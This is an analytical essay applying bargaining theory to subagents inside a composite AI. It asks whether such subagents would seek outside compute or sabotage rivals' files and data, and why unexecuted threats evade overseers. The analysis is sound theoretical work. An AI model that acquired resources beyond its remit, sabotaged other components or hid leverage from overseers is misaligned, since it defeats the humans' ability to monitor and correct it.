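# Whether subagents competing for leverage inside a composite AI gather outside resources or sabotage each other

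## Composite agents, subagents and fallbacks

A composite agent is a system whose choices result from several goal-directed parts, called subagents. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the idea to describe an AI that has more than one goal and no single ranking that settles every conflict between them. The subagents have to reach some agreement before the whole system can act, and bargaining theory, a branch of economics, studies such agreements.

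Suppose an AI has a fixed stock of computing power and two subagents, one that wants the compute for experiments and one that wants it for answering users' requests. If they agree on a schedule, they can put all of the compute to good use, and the total they can then share is the joint value, S. If they fail to agree, each gets only its fallback, which may be a small reserved allotment or nothing. Economists call this the disagreement point, written d1 for one subagent and d2 for the other. A subagent with a good fallback loses less by turning down a poor offer, and its partner knows this. Leverage is whatever lets a subagent get a larger share of an agreement, and a good fallback is one source of it.

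Suppose each subagent wants more say over the compute. It could raise its own fallback by gaining resources, compute or allies outside the composite, which is outward leverage-seeking. Or it could damage its rival, hide information or waste assets they share, which is inward leverage-seeking. Almost nobody has asked in print which of these it would choose, or which would be worse for people. Any answer has to be inferred from work on related problems, starting with the reasons for describing one agent as several.

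### Why anyone models an agent as a committee

Theorists usually model an agent as maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The standard defence of this model rests on coherence theorems. Roughly, an agent whose choices fit no utility function is either wasting resources or open to exploitation.

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) answered with an example about pizza. An agent prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap them back and forth for free. Its preferences aren't circular, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades and collect a fee at each step. No utility function fits this behavior, because it would have to rank pepperoni above, below or equal to mushroom,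 and the agent's choices match none of these rankings.

Suppose one member of a two-member committee likes pepperoni, the other likes mushrooms, and the committee accepts a change only if neither member loses by it. Each member will veto a swap that removes its preferred topping, but both will allow the missing topping to be added. Wentworth argues more generally that, for any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, some committee of utility maximisers with a unanimity rule will reproduce them.

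John Wentworth's real interest was financial markets. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he explains that he had hoped to treat a market as a single utility maximiser, because that would make it simpler to reason about. He then ran into a result economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent. Even an ideal market, from which no trader can extract free money, generally has no utility function, because trading moves wealth between traders. The market's later choices therefore depend on the path it took, even where prices end up the same.

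Four years after the pizza post, Wentworth withdrew part of the claim. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a co-author, has two people, John and David, choosing one pizza with a veto each. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom. Anchovy causes the trouble, because David ranks it above both and John ranks it below both. From mushroom, John blocks a move to anchovy; from anchovy, David blocks a move to pepperoni. They would do better to sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto with some probability, David gives up his with another, and they pick the two probabilities so that anchovy turns up exactly as often as before. The only net change is that some of the chance of ending with mushroom becomes a chance of ending with pepperoni, which suits them both. Once the parts have struck every bargain of this kind, they behave as a single utility maximiser. (The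 original pizza agent has no such gain on offer. It would count as a utility maximiser under the looser definition in the later post, where an agent may decline swaps between options of equal utility.)

The post lists several gaps in the argument. John and David need similar beliefs about which offers will come along, and in the simplest version they look ahead when they sign but not when they trade. The most important gap for the question of leverage, which the post mentions only briefly, is that many different contracts would leave both parties better off, so they have to bargain over which one to sign. If they cannot reach a deal, or cannot bind themselves to keep it, the composite presumably stays a committee, and each member's fallback still matters.

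### The Nash bargaining solution

A bargaining rule takes the fallbacks and the joint value and returns each subagent's share. The best known is the one that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which picks the agreement with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks. For two subagents who divide S into shares x1 and x2, the rule is:

maximise (x1 − d1) × (x2 − d2), subject to x1 + x2 = S

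If value passes between the two at a constant rate, and S is larger than the two fallbacks together, the solution takes a simple form. Each subagent gets its fallback plus half of whatever is left over:

x1 = d1 + (S − d1 − d2) / 2

x2 = d2 + (S − d1 − d2) / 2

In the opening case, suppose the compute is worth 100 under an agreed schedule. Without agreement, the experimenting subagent can still do work worth 20, and the one that answers requests can do work worth 10. Agreement therefore creates an extra 70. Under the rule, each gains 35, so the experimenter ends with 55 and its partner with 45. The product of the gains is 35 × 35 = 1,225. An even split of 50 each would give gains of 30 and 40, whose product is only 1,200, so it is not the split the rule produces. The experimenter gets ten more than its partner only because its fallback is ten higher, and changing either fallback would change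 the split.

Nash's rule appeals to people who model minds largely because it doesn't require comparing one subagent's satisfaction with another's. If one party measures its utility in units half the size, every product of gains doubles and the best agreement stays the same. The rule does depend on the zero point from which each party counts its gains, and the fallback sets that point.

The product is also closely related to the geometric mean. For two numbers, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, and, as *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, taking a square root never changes which option ranks highest. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) places Nash bargaining in a larger family of techniques that maximise geometric averages, and applies the family to the self as well as to the world. One mind can be treated as a bargain between its parts, where each part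 has a weight and the weights add up to one. The mind then chooses the action that maximises the product of the parts' gains, each raised to the power of that part's weight.

In one of his examples, two thirds of a person wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. Let p be the fraction of time spent saving the world. The weighted arithmetic mean of the two interests, (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p), is highest when p is 1, so no time goes to video games. The weighted geometric mean, p^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(1/3), is highest when p is 2/3, which leaves a third of the time for video games.

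He adds a complication that matters for any talk of subagents. The person might be in any of five situations, and an hour of effort does one unit of good in the least promising and five in the most. If the love of games is one subagent that cares about total playing time, the bargain gives it all the time in the two least promising situations and none in the other three. If the modeller instead splits it into five smaller subagents with the same total weight, each caring only about play in its own situation, a fifth of the time goes to games even in the most promising situation. Any claim about how much a subagent can extract therefore depends on how the modeller divided the person into subagents.

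### Ngo's coalitional frame

Garrabrant's parts have weights but no tactics. Richard Ngo, in *Coalitional agency* (2024), comes closer to subagents that manoeuvre. He starts from a worry that the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs will become simpler and more systematic until each AI maximises one narrow thing, which he calls a squiggle. Existing goals might resist that process, in his view, and he describes the resistance with a "coalitional frame" that makes three assumptions:

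1. An agent's goals behave like subagents that pursue their own interests with awareness of their situation, including an interest in their own survival.
2. The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this and the ordinary goals shapes how the ordinary goals develop.
3. Incentives from outside do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but they do affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

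On these assumptions, a fairly stupid subagent can keep its influence over a much cleverer coalition because it secured its terms early. Ngo compares this to the influence his childhood goals still have on him.

He raises objections to his own assumptions. The objection to the second is that a training algorithm adjusts a neural network whether or not the network agrees, so the network's goals may not affect how they change. He answers that AIs may eventually influence their own training, for example by selecting the data, choosing what to explore based on how that will shape them, or persuading the people in charge. The objection to the third is that nothing obvious enforces a promise between subagents, and later versions of an AI would face heavy pressure to break burdensome promises made by earlier versions. He hopes that a habit of self-trust could make up for the lack of enforcement,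 but says he hasn't worked this out.

One implication Ngo draws is that a subagent whose goals match what people want might gain influence inside an AI because it could easily warn humans that other subagents are misaligned. It could gain this influence without ever giving the warning. Such a subagent has threat capacity, the ability to harm a rival if talks fail. Ngo doesn't discuss whether subagents would put their effort into threats of this kind or into resources of their own.

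### Latent goals, designed councils and teams of instances

The phrase "composite AI" covers three rather different things, and the bargaining picture suits some of them much better than others.

A single neural network may contain several goals that nobody put there as separate parts. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, suggests that an AI learns about different goals in training and that one can then think of it as made of "smaller AIs", one of which tracks helpfulness to the user while another tracks harmlessness. His test for when to talk this way, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a thing helps predict what it does. For a composite, this must be true of both the whole and its parts, as it is for a corporation with departments but not for a random crowd.

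Designers can also build a council deliberately by writing down several utility functions and a rule for combining them, as in Wentworth's committee. Bargaining theory applies most directly here because the designers have specified the members' interests and voting weights, and can also specify what happens if the members disagree. Whether a member can improve its fallback then depends on what the design lets it affect.

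The most familiar composite agent in practice is a team of agent instances, either copies of one model or different models, each with its own instructions, working on a common task. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) treats such agents as players who choose which group to belong to. It uses a prompt that asks an agent to compare joining a new group with staying where it is. The agent considers the capabilities in each group, whether they complement one another, how well each group should perform and how much overhead coordination would add, then states a preference based on expected value per member. Staying put is therefore a fallback that the agent can reason about explicitly. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) looks for alliances within a team in the agents' internal neural representations, on the grounds that behaviour alone can fail to reveal subgroups or can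 mislead an observer about them.

The differences affect what leverage-seeking could mean. An instance with its own tools could plausibly rent a server or delete another instance's files. A latent goal can affect the world only through the output of the whole network, and it sits in the same weights as the goals it competes with. This contrast is an inference from how the systems work, not a finding from any of these papers, but it makes latent goals the hardest case. They also have the most developed mathematical theory.

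### Subagents as probability distributions

A language model outputs a probability distribution over the next piece of text. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) treats any such distribution as an agent, on the view that an agent expects, and so in a sense favours, the outcomes it tries to bring about. The paper defines an agent's utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the agent gave it, because standard training pushes a network to maximise that quantity.

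Subagents combine by logarithmic pooling. Write P1(o), P2(o) and so on for the probabilities that the subagents give to outcome o, and β1, β2 and so on for weights that add up to one. The composite's probability for o is then:

P(o) = P1(o)^β1 × P2(o)^β2 × … / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule is Garrabrant's weighted geometric mean again, applied to probabilities. It also suits the architecture of most networks, which end by computing a score for each option and converting the scores into probabilities. Any way of splitting those scores into a sum amounts to a logarithmic pool.

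A subagent benefits from membership if its expected utility is higher when the pool sets the outcome than when its own distribution does. An invented example with three outcomes, A, B and C, shows how all members can benefit at once. One subagent gives the outcomes probabilities of 9%, 1% and 90%, and the other gives them 1%, 9% and 90%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives about 3%, 3% and 94%. Each subagent's expected log score rises from −0.358 under its own distribution to −0.318 under the pool, because the pool lowers the probability of outcomes that either subagent finds very unlikely and raises the probability of the one they agree on. A simple average gives 5%, 5% and 90%, and both subagents' scores fall to −0.445.

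Lee and colleagues prove the general versions. With simple averaging, one member of a group can gain only if another loses. The same holds for two subagents with different views when there are only two possible outcomes, even under logarithmic pooling. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling allows some groups in which every member strictly gains. Other groups are incompatible under any choice of weights, and a subagent that gains by joining a group may itself have parts that lose.

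They also derive a result about training. Suppose developers raise the weight on a benevolent persona while keeping the network's overall behaviour close to what it was. If the increase is large enough relative to the permitted change, and no other friendly component loses weight, then a component that pushes behaviour the opposite way must gain weight too. Users of language models call a similar pattern the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of a video-game hero.

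These results show what must hold if a network's output is a pool of this kind. They give no evidence that any network contains subagents in a richer sense. One of the theorems shows that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be split into any number of distinct subagents from two upwards, so a decomposition is always available, whatever goes on inside the network. Lee and colleagues say that their components need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona, and that the names are heuristic.

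The theory is also of limited use for this question because it describes which coalitions could please all their members but does not model members competing for position. Its nearest equivalent to a fallback is the score a subagent expects when its own distribution sets the outcome. That score depends only on the subagent's distribution, so no subagent can raise its own score by acquiring compute or lower a rival's by sabotage. Even in the Waluigi result, the opposing component gains weight through arithmetic, not through any action it takes.

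### Whether the parts are agents at all

Some people with a background in neuroscience reject the whole approach. Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1986) made the idea of a mind built from many small agents popular with computer scientists, but these critics consider it a useful metaphor that is mostly false. Goals do compete in parallel in a human brain, but planning several steps ahead takes most of the brain's higher areas working together, and they can plan for only one goal at a time. At most, then, the whole person schemes for whichever goal is active, and the goals don't scheme against each other. Someone trying to save money who quickly orders a pizza before he can think about the price has in effect outwitted himself, without any separate planner devoted to getting pizza. The critics expect advanced AI built on language models to be similar. It will have components with different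 abilities and tendencies, and calling them agents will add little.

Self-deception is the obvious counterexample. People pursue status while sincerely denying it, which looks like one goal circumventing another without the person's knowledge. The critics reply that simple learned associations could produce the same behaviour, because a thought that led to discomfort in the past becomes easier to avoid without any planning. Neither side has decisive evidence. Kulveit expects the first AI with general human-level abilities to be about as composite as a single human mind, but that settles little because people disagree about the human mind.

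Ngo shares some of the doubt. His first assumption requires subagents to have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and of their circumstances. When he wrote, researchers were still debating whether whole AI systems have it, and he calls the claim about subagents even more speculative. He finds it plausible for high-level subagents that correspond to broad worldviews, and less plausible the lower the level. He supports it by saying that internal conflict in humans is hard to describe without assuming it, which the neuroscientific critics deny.

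To improve its fallback on purpose, a subagent must know it has a rival, foresee a negotiation and prepare for it. If latent goals cannot plan, two of them may still pull a network in different directions and waste effort, but neither will hoard compute or sabotage the other's work to bargain better. The objection that latent goals cannot plan is much weaker for a team of instances, because each member is a complete model that can make its own plans.

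## Why raising one's own fallback and lowering a rival's can pay equally

In a team of AI instances, where each member can plan, a subagent could work out what its share of an agreement depends on. Under Nash's rule two subagents split the surplus, the part of S left over after both fallbacks, equally, and the first one's share simplifies to:

x1 = (S + d1 − d2) / 2

If the first subagent raises its own fallback, d1, by one unit, the surplus shrinks by one unit. The subagent gains the full unit but loses half a unit from its share of the surplus, so it ends up half a unit ahead. If it instead lowers its rival's fallback, d2, by one unit, the surplus grows by one unit and it gets half of that. The rival loses half a unit in both cases. As long as S stays fixed, what each subagent ends up with depends only on the gap between the two fallbacks.

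This result assumes that the subagents split the surplus equally, keep binding agreements and can pass value to each other at a constant rate. It also assumes that they know S and both fallbacks and are indifferent to risk. Even then, the equality is easily broken.

### Two subagents sharing compute

In a second example with the experimenter and its partner, an agreed schedule is still worth 100, but each now has a reserved allotment worth 20 if they fail to agree. The surplus is therefore 60, and each ends up with 50. These figures are invented.

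The experimenter could gain access to an outside server that raises its fallback to 40. If the server is useful only when talks fail, S stays at 100, and the experimenter gets 60 and its rival 40. If the server also adds 20 to what the two can achieve together, S rises to 120, and the experimenter gets 70 and its rival 50.

The experimenter could instead corrupt the data that its rival's reserved allotment depends on, which would cut the rival's fallback to 0. If the joint schedule doesn't need that data, the split is again 60 to 40. If it does, and S falls to 80, the experimenter gets 50, the same as before the sabotage, and its rival gets 30.

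| What the experimenter does | S | d1 | d2 | Its share | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Gains a resource useful only on breakdown | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Gains a resource that also helps the joint work | 120 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Damages only the rival's fallback | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Damages the rival's fallback and the joint work | 80 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 30 |

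The two strategies benefit a subagent equally only if neither affects the joint value, S. If a resource adds as much to S as to its owner's fallback, the rival's payoff doesn't change. If sabotage takes as much from S as from the victim's fallback, the saboteur gains nothing, and if it takes more from S than that, the saboteur loses. These effects on S will often favour seeking outside resources, but not always, because a subagent that neglects the joint work while seeking them also lowers S.

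The rival can respond in the same way. If both subagents gather outside resources and raise their fallbacks to 40, they are back to 50 each, and the same is true if they sabotage each other and cut both fallbacks to 0. But the two races differ in how much the subagents would lose by failing to agree. They would lose the whole 100 with fallbacks of 0, but only 20 between them with fallbacks of 40. If each fallback rose above 50, no agreement could leave both better off.

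### Who pays for the attempt

Both courses probably use up some of the experimenter's own resources. Suppose either one uses up 5. In the cases where the experimenter would have had 60, it now has 55, a gain of 5 instead of 10. Its rival still gets 40.

A cost that comes out of shared assets works differently. If the experimenter uses 5 units of the common budget to raise its fallback to 40, S falls to 95. The experimenter then gets (95 + 40 − 20) / 2, which is 57.5, and its rival gets 37.5. Each has paid half of the bill, including the subagent that the spending was meant to weaken. (This assumes that the spending lowers both fallbacks by the same amount or leaves both alone.)

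So a subagent with access to the common budget will gain from some projects that shrink the total. If an attempt costs 15 and moves the split by 10, a subagent that pays for it alone ends up with 45 instead of 50. If the money comes from shared assets, it ends up with 52.5 and its rival with 32.5, so it gains even though their total falls from 100 to 85. The arithmetic is the same whether the subagent spends the money on servers or on sabotage.

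When the two courses bring equal benefits, the easier one is the better choice. Deleting a file may take a subagent one command, whereas renting a server takes an account, a means of payment and probably somebody's permission. In another system, the files may be backed up and compute may be easy to buy. The share formula leaves out these differences in difficulty, so the equality is not a good basis for predicting which course a subagent will take.

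### More than two subagents

With n subagents the surplus is S minus the sum of all the fallbacks, here called D, and an equal split gives subagent i:

x_i = d_i + (S − D) / n

Among n subagents, one that raises its own fallback by one unit gains that unit but loses 1/n of a unit because the surplus shrinks, for a net gain of 1 − 1/n. Lowering one rival's fallback by a unit gains it only 1/n. With two subagents, either move gains half a unit. With ten, raising its own fallback gains a subagent nine times as much as lowering a rival's.

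Suppose there are five subagents, S is 200 and every fallback is 20, so each subagent gets 40. If one raises its fallback by 20, it gets 56 and the others get 36 each. If it cuts one rival's fallback to zero, the victim gets 24, while the saboteur and the three bystanders get 44 each. Each of the four that gain would therefore prefer that another subagent put in the effort of sabotage and risked retaliation.

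Sabotage can match building up one's own fallback if one act hits every rival at once. Lowering each rival's fallback by one unit gains the saboteur 1 − 1/n, the same as raising its own by one unit. In the example, wiping out all four rivals' fallbacks gives the saboteur 56, but this takes 80 units of damage to match the effect of adding 20 units to its own fallback. Sabotage is therefore attractive only if all the rivals depend on a single target, such as a storage system that holds their reserves. Such a target probably supports the joint work as well, in which case S falls too.

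This assumes that an agreement must include every subagent and that, if they can't reach one, each has only its own fallback. In a real team, three of the five might well keep working together.

### Unequal splits

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, reviews the usual reasons for expecting the surplus to divide equally. Nash assumed that the outcome wastes nothing and does not depend on how the parties are labelled. Those two assumptions are enough to give an equal split when two parties have the same preferences over a simple pie. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which the parties take turns making offers and the pie shrinks with each refusal, gives a nearly equal split. Rasmusen adds a model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The side with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it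 has less reason to be tough, and this pulls the two sides towards an even split.

These models also show when the split is uneven. A party that is more impatient gets less in Rubinstein's model, and one that is more averse to risk gets less in Rasmusen's. Let w be the fraction of the surplus that the first subagent can win:

x1 = d1 + w × (S − d1 − d2)

A subagent that can win a share w of the surplus now gains 1 − w by raising its own fallback one unit and w by lowering its rival's by the same amount. If its share is 70%, it gains 0.3 from the first and 0.7 from the second, while its weaker rival would gain 0.7 and 0.3. If the formula carries over, the stronger bargainer has more reason to attack and the weaker one has more reason to build up its own position.

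*A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) raises a deeper objection to the equal split. In standard theory, the parties' strength in a fight determines their fallbacks but has no effect on how they divide the surplus. Esteban and Sákovics see no reason why power should matter for the first and not the second. In their example, two siblings inherit ten euros. A legal fight would waste seven and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. Dividing the seven euros saved equally would give them 5.5 and 4.5. But the siblings could first guarantee each other the two euros and the one euro, and argue only about the rest. A fight over the rest would also favour the stronger sibling, so they would settle another part of it on the same terms, and so on until nothing was in dispute. The stronger sibling ends up with 20/3 euros and the weaker with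 10/3, the same two-to-one ratio as their strength.

That rule would change the compute example a good deal. Suppose the ratio between the fallbacks predicts how any fight would go, at every stage. Then raising one's fallback from 20 to 40 gets about 67 out of 100, but cutting the rival's from 20 to 0 gets all 100, because the rival would come away with nothing from a fight of any size. From an equal start, a small rise in one's own fallback still gains about as much as an equally small cut to the rival's. Esteban and Sákovics don't discuss sabotage, and this is only their rule applied to other numbers, but it shows how much the equality depends on the equal split.

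### When value doesn't transfer

The equality also depends on a common currency. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example with two hot-dog vendors, who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor makes $3 per customer and the other $1, and if they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Acting independently, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their best joint plan is for the $3 vendor to go to the beach and the $1 vendor to go to the airport, earning $600 and $80.

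If they can pay each other, the $3 vendor hands over $160 and they end up with $440 and $240, each $140 more than if they shared the beach. If they can't, the best they can do is randomise who gets the beach. Under Nash's rule they toss a fair coin, for average earnings of $420 and $140. A rule that makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible would instead give them $360 and $160. Kalai and Kalai point out that the major rules for bargaining and arbitration all agree when side payments are possible, but differ when they aren't.

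The effect on leverage is easy to calculate, though Kalai and Kalai do not do so. Without side payments, each dollar the $1 vendor gives up brings the $3 vendor three dollars. Under Nash's rule, the $3 vendor then gains 50 cents from each dollar added to its own fallback and $1.50 from each dollar taken off its rival's. The $1 vendor gains 50 cents and about 17 cents, respectively. So the $3 vendor has much more to gain from sabotage, and the $1 vendor from improving its own fallback, even though they are equally skilled at bargaining.

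Measuring both fallbacks in dollars makes the comparison possible. But if one subagent cares about the number of experiments it runs and another about the number of users it satisfies, and neither can compensate the other, no common unit measures changes in both fallbacks. We can still estimate how much acquiring a particular server or carrying out a particular deletion would change the agreement, but we can't say in general whether raising its own fallback or lowering its rival's gains a subagent more.

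### Nash's variable threats

So far the fallbacks have been facts that a subagent can change with some effort before bargaining. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), each party instead begins by choosing and declaring a threat, meaning what it will do if the talks fail. The two threats together determine the fallbacks, and the parties then bargain from there.

When value transfers freely, the parties will carry out the best joint plan if they agree, as they expect to. Their threats therefore don't affect S and can change only d1 − d2. The first party picks the threat that maximizes its own fallback payoff minus its rival's, and the rival picks the one that minimizes the same difference. A threat that adds ten to one's own fallback payoff is thus as good as one that takes ten from the rival's. This makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game, even when the parties have a great deal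 to gain from working together.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, have a small game in which this makes a surprising difference. One player chooses the row and the other chooses the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Nash's solution splits the maximum joint payoff of 3 unequally, giving the row player 2 and the column player 1, even though each can guarantee the same average payoff, 0, whatever the other does. The row player gets one more because, without cooperation, it could choose Top and finish one ahead of the column player in either column.

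### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai derived this solution another way and called it the CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive. They split any two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players get the average of their payoffs, so their interests are identical. In the competitive part, each player gets half the difference between its payoff and the other's, so their interests are opposed. The parts add up to the original game. A player's CoCo value is the highest payoff available in the cooperative part plus the payoff it can guarantee itself in the competitive part.

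For the vendors, the cooperative part is worth $340 each, half of the $680 they can earn by separating. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the $3 vendor gains $100 and the $1 vendor loses $100. Adding the two parts gives values of $440 and $240, as before. Neither vendor has to do anything spiteful to gain leverage here, because each would go to the beach anyway without talks. Kalai and Kalai note that this is a coincidence. In other games, a player's best threat may be something the player would never do for its own sake.

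The CoCo value can also be used to price information. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes a case where the vendors face different numbers of customers and earn different margins, and their values are $95 and $145. It then makes beach demand depend on the weather. Sun and cloud are equally likely, and the number of beach customers doubles in sun and falls to zero under cloud. Average demand is unchanged, but the first vendor now knows the weather in advance, and the values become $115 and $145. The forecast raises the joint value by $20, all of which goes to the first vendor. This happens because the forecast is useful both in the joint plan and in a fight, like the server in the compute example that added as much to S as to its owner's fallback.

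The method needs side payments. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) extends a similar decomposition to bargaining problems more generally, and shows that Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies it and doesn't depend on the units used to measure anyone's utility.

### What a threat is worth to a spoiler

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by Diffractor, describes a drawback of the CoCo value. Suppose you gain access to an option that is worth nothing to you but that your rival would pay $1,000 to avoid. Your rival's fallback drops by $1,000 and yours stays the same, so the difference between them grows by $1,000. You get half of that increase, which means you can demand $500 for leaving the option alone. Nobody gets hurt, and the joint value doesn't change. Diffractor worries that such a rule rewards everyone for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other,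 purely for use in negotiations.

A threat is worth less if carrying it out would also hurt the threatener. If it would cost the rival h and the threatener c, it is worth (h − c) / 2. A threat that would cost the rival $1,000 and the threatener $400 is worth $300, and one that would cost each of them $1,000 is worth nothing.

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the analysis to any number of players by letting every group threaten everyone outside it. In one of their examples, a large number of people need a regulator's approval before they can produce anything. Under the simple formula for n subagents, the regulator would get only an equal share, because its refusal would leave everyone with nothing, including itself. In Kohlberg and Neyman's solution, the regulator's position is worth 25% of total output, because only a minority that includes the regulator can stop the majority from getting ahead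 of it by blocking production.

Two regulators' positions are together worth 42% of output if both must approve, but only 8.5% if either one's approval is enough. Penalizing regulators who block production for no good reason also makes their positions less valuable, even if none ever does so, because it weakens the threat. If a regulator can expect to pay a fraction c of the output lost, the position's value is multiplied by (1 − c)², so an expected penalty of half the loss cuts the value from 25% to about 6%.

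The same seems likely to hold for a composite agent in which one subagent can veto the whole system's actions. That subagent could extract a lot without holding outside resources or damaging anything, but it would lose most of this power if a second subagent could approve those actions instead.

### Threat capacity and executed sabotage

In the compute example, cutting the rival's fallback to 0 gave a split of 60 to 40 as long as S stayed at 100. The experimenter could have cut that fallback in two ways. It may already have corrupted its rival's data, in which case the damage has probably spread to the joint work. Or it may only be able to corrupt the data, and have made clear that it will if the talks fail. This second case is threat capacity, and the data is still intact when the subagents sign their agreement.

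On the formula alone, threat capacity is therefore at least as good for its owner, and usually better. It is also harder for outsiders to notice. An overseer looking for deleted files and wasted compute would find none, even though the threat had already changed the shares. Ngo's subagent with the unspoken warning is an example.

One reason a subagent might carry out sabotage instead of just threatening it is that a threat has to be believed. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observes that military planners traditionally look at an enemy's capabilities and not its intentions, whereas deterrence depends on intentions. Saying that one would fight doesn't make it true, and even if it is true, others may not believe it. Data that is already corrupt lowers the rival's fallback whatever the rival believes. A subagent that cannot commit itself to following through on a threat may therefore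 gain leverage from sabotage only by carrying it out now.

Nash's model avoids this problem by assuming that the parties can commit themselves. Kalai and Kalai quote the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who describe bargaining with variable threats as a situation where each side can choose a way to retaliate and bind itself to it. Threats are much less effective without that power. Diffractor points out that a party that chose its fallback only to hurt the other side would regret the choice as soon as the talks failed, and suggests rules that count only fallbacks a party would actually want to use. One commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that an agent that chooses its policies in advance might sensibly choose to carry out its threats, since having that policy gets it a better deal.

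Even a well-founded threat can end in damage if the parties know different things. Suppose a subagent has bound itself to delete its rival's files unless it gets $500, because it believes the loss would cost the rival $1,000. If the rival has a hidden backup and would lose only $100, it will refuse to pay, and the subagent will delete the files. In the same paper, Kalai and Kalai cite Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 result that when people have private information, there may be no procedure that always gets them to the best joint outcome. Kalai and Kalai's own solution avoids this problem only by assuming that everyone can check the relevant facts afterwards. It may never be possible to check a subagent's private estimate of what an outcome is worth to it.

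Doubt about the other side's character can have a similar effect. Rasmusen describes a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which there is a small chance that a party is too stubborn ever to give way. Ordinary parties then have a reason to hold out for a while to pass as stubborn, which may delay agreement. Rasmusen's own model involves no misunderstanding, but talks can still fail because each side accepts some risk of failure in return for a larger share. In his first numerical example they fail half the time, but he shows that the rate falls close to zero under other assumptions about how toughness causes breakdown, so the 50% is not a forecast. If the parties have bound themselves to their threats, they carry them out whenever talks fail.

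*Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option* (Heinicke, Mill and Orzen, 2024) tested what people do with a threat of this sort. Two players, each with a known fallback, exchanged offers to divide 100 tokens within a time limit. In some games, one player could respond to a failed negotiation by going "nuclear", which devastated the other's payoff and badly damaged their own. The players met only once, so nobody could gain by carrying out the threat, and so a purely selfish player never would. In one version, the player had to arm the option first, in full view of the other.

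Some players used the option anyway. Players who faced the threat earned considerably less than in games without it, but players who held it earned no more on average. They did better only against partners who bargained especially hard. The threat made agreement more common, but mostly in games where the two fallbacks together were worth at least the 100 tokens, so agreeing gained the pair nothing. All of these effects were stronger in the version where the player had to arm the option.

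This experiment does not directly test Nash's theory, because arming the option did not bind anyone to use it. It may more closely resemble the situation of subagents that can harm each other but can't make firm commitments. The players were human, though, and Heinicke and colleagues explain the results partly by spite and impulsiveness, which AI subagents may or may not share.

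## Leaving, staying without agreement, and finding allies

The fallback has so far been a single number, but talks can fail in more than one way. A subagent's exit option is what it would get if it left the composite for good. Its impasse payoff is what it gets while it stays and keeps disagreeing. The experimenter's reserved allotment of compute is an impasse payoff, because it can run small jobs there while the argument over the schedule goes on. A place waiting for it in another system is an exit option, because taking it would end the argument.

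Economists have often treated exit options as fallbacks in Nash's formula. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains why this can give the wrong answer, drawing partly on a 1986 paper by Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky.

### Why a poor exit option buys nothing

Suppose two subagents are dividing 100 units in Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, and each round of delay reduces the value of whatever each eventually gets by 1%. The only stable outcome is for the subagent making the first offer to keep about 50.25 and offer the other 49.75. The other gains nothing by refusing, because it could then keep about 50.25 in the next round, which is worth the same 49.75 after the 1% loss. As the delay between offers shrinks, the split approaches 50 and 50.

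If one of the subagents has an exit option worth 30, it could threaten to leave unless it gets 60. Its partner has no reason to believe the threat, because the subagent would get 30 by leaving and gets about 50 by staying. The split remains 50 and 50. If the exit option is worth 60, the subagent would leave rather than accept 50, so its partner has to match the 60 and keeps 40.

An impasse payoff affects the split whether or not anyone believes a threat. Suppose an endless deadlock would be worth 30 in total to one subagent and nothing to the other. The first keeps collecting while they argue, so delay hurts it less. The share formula uses this impasse payoff as its fallback, so it gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65. Binmore and colleagues give the example of a strike, where the relevant fallbacks are what the two sides receive during the strike.

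| Exit options | Impasse payoffs | Split of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| 30 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 60 and 40 |
| 0 and 0 | 30 and 0 | 65 and 35 |
| 0 and 40 | 30 and 0 | 60 and 40 |

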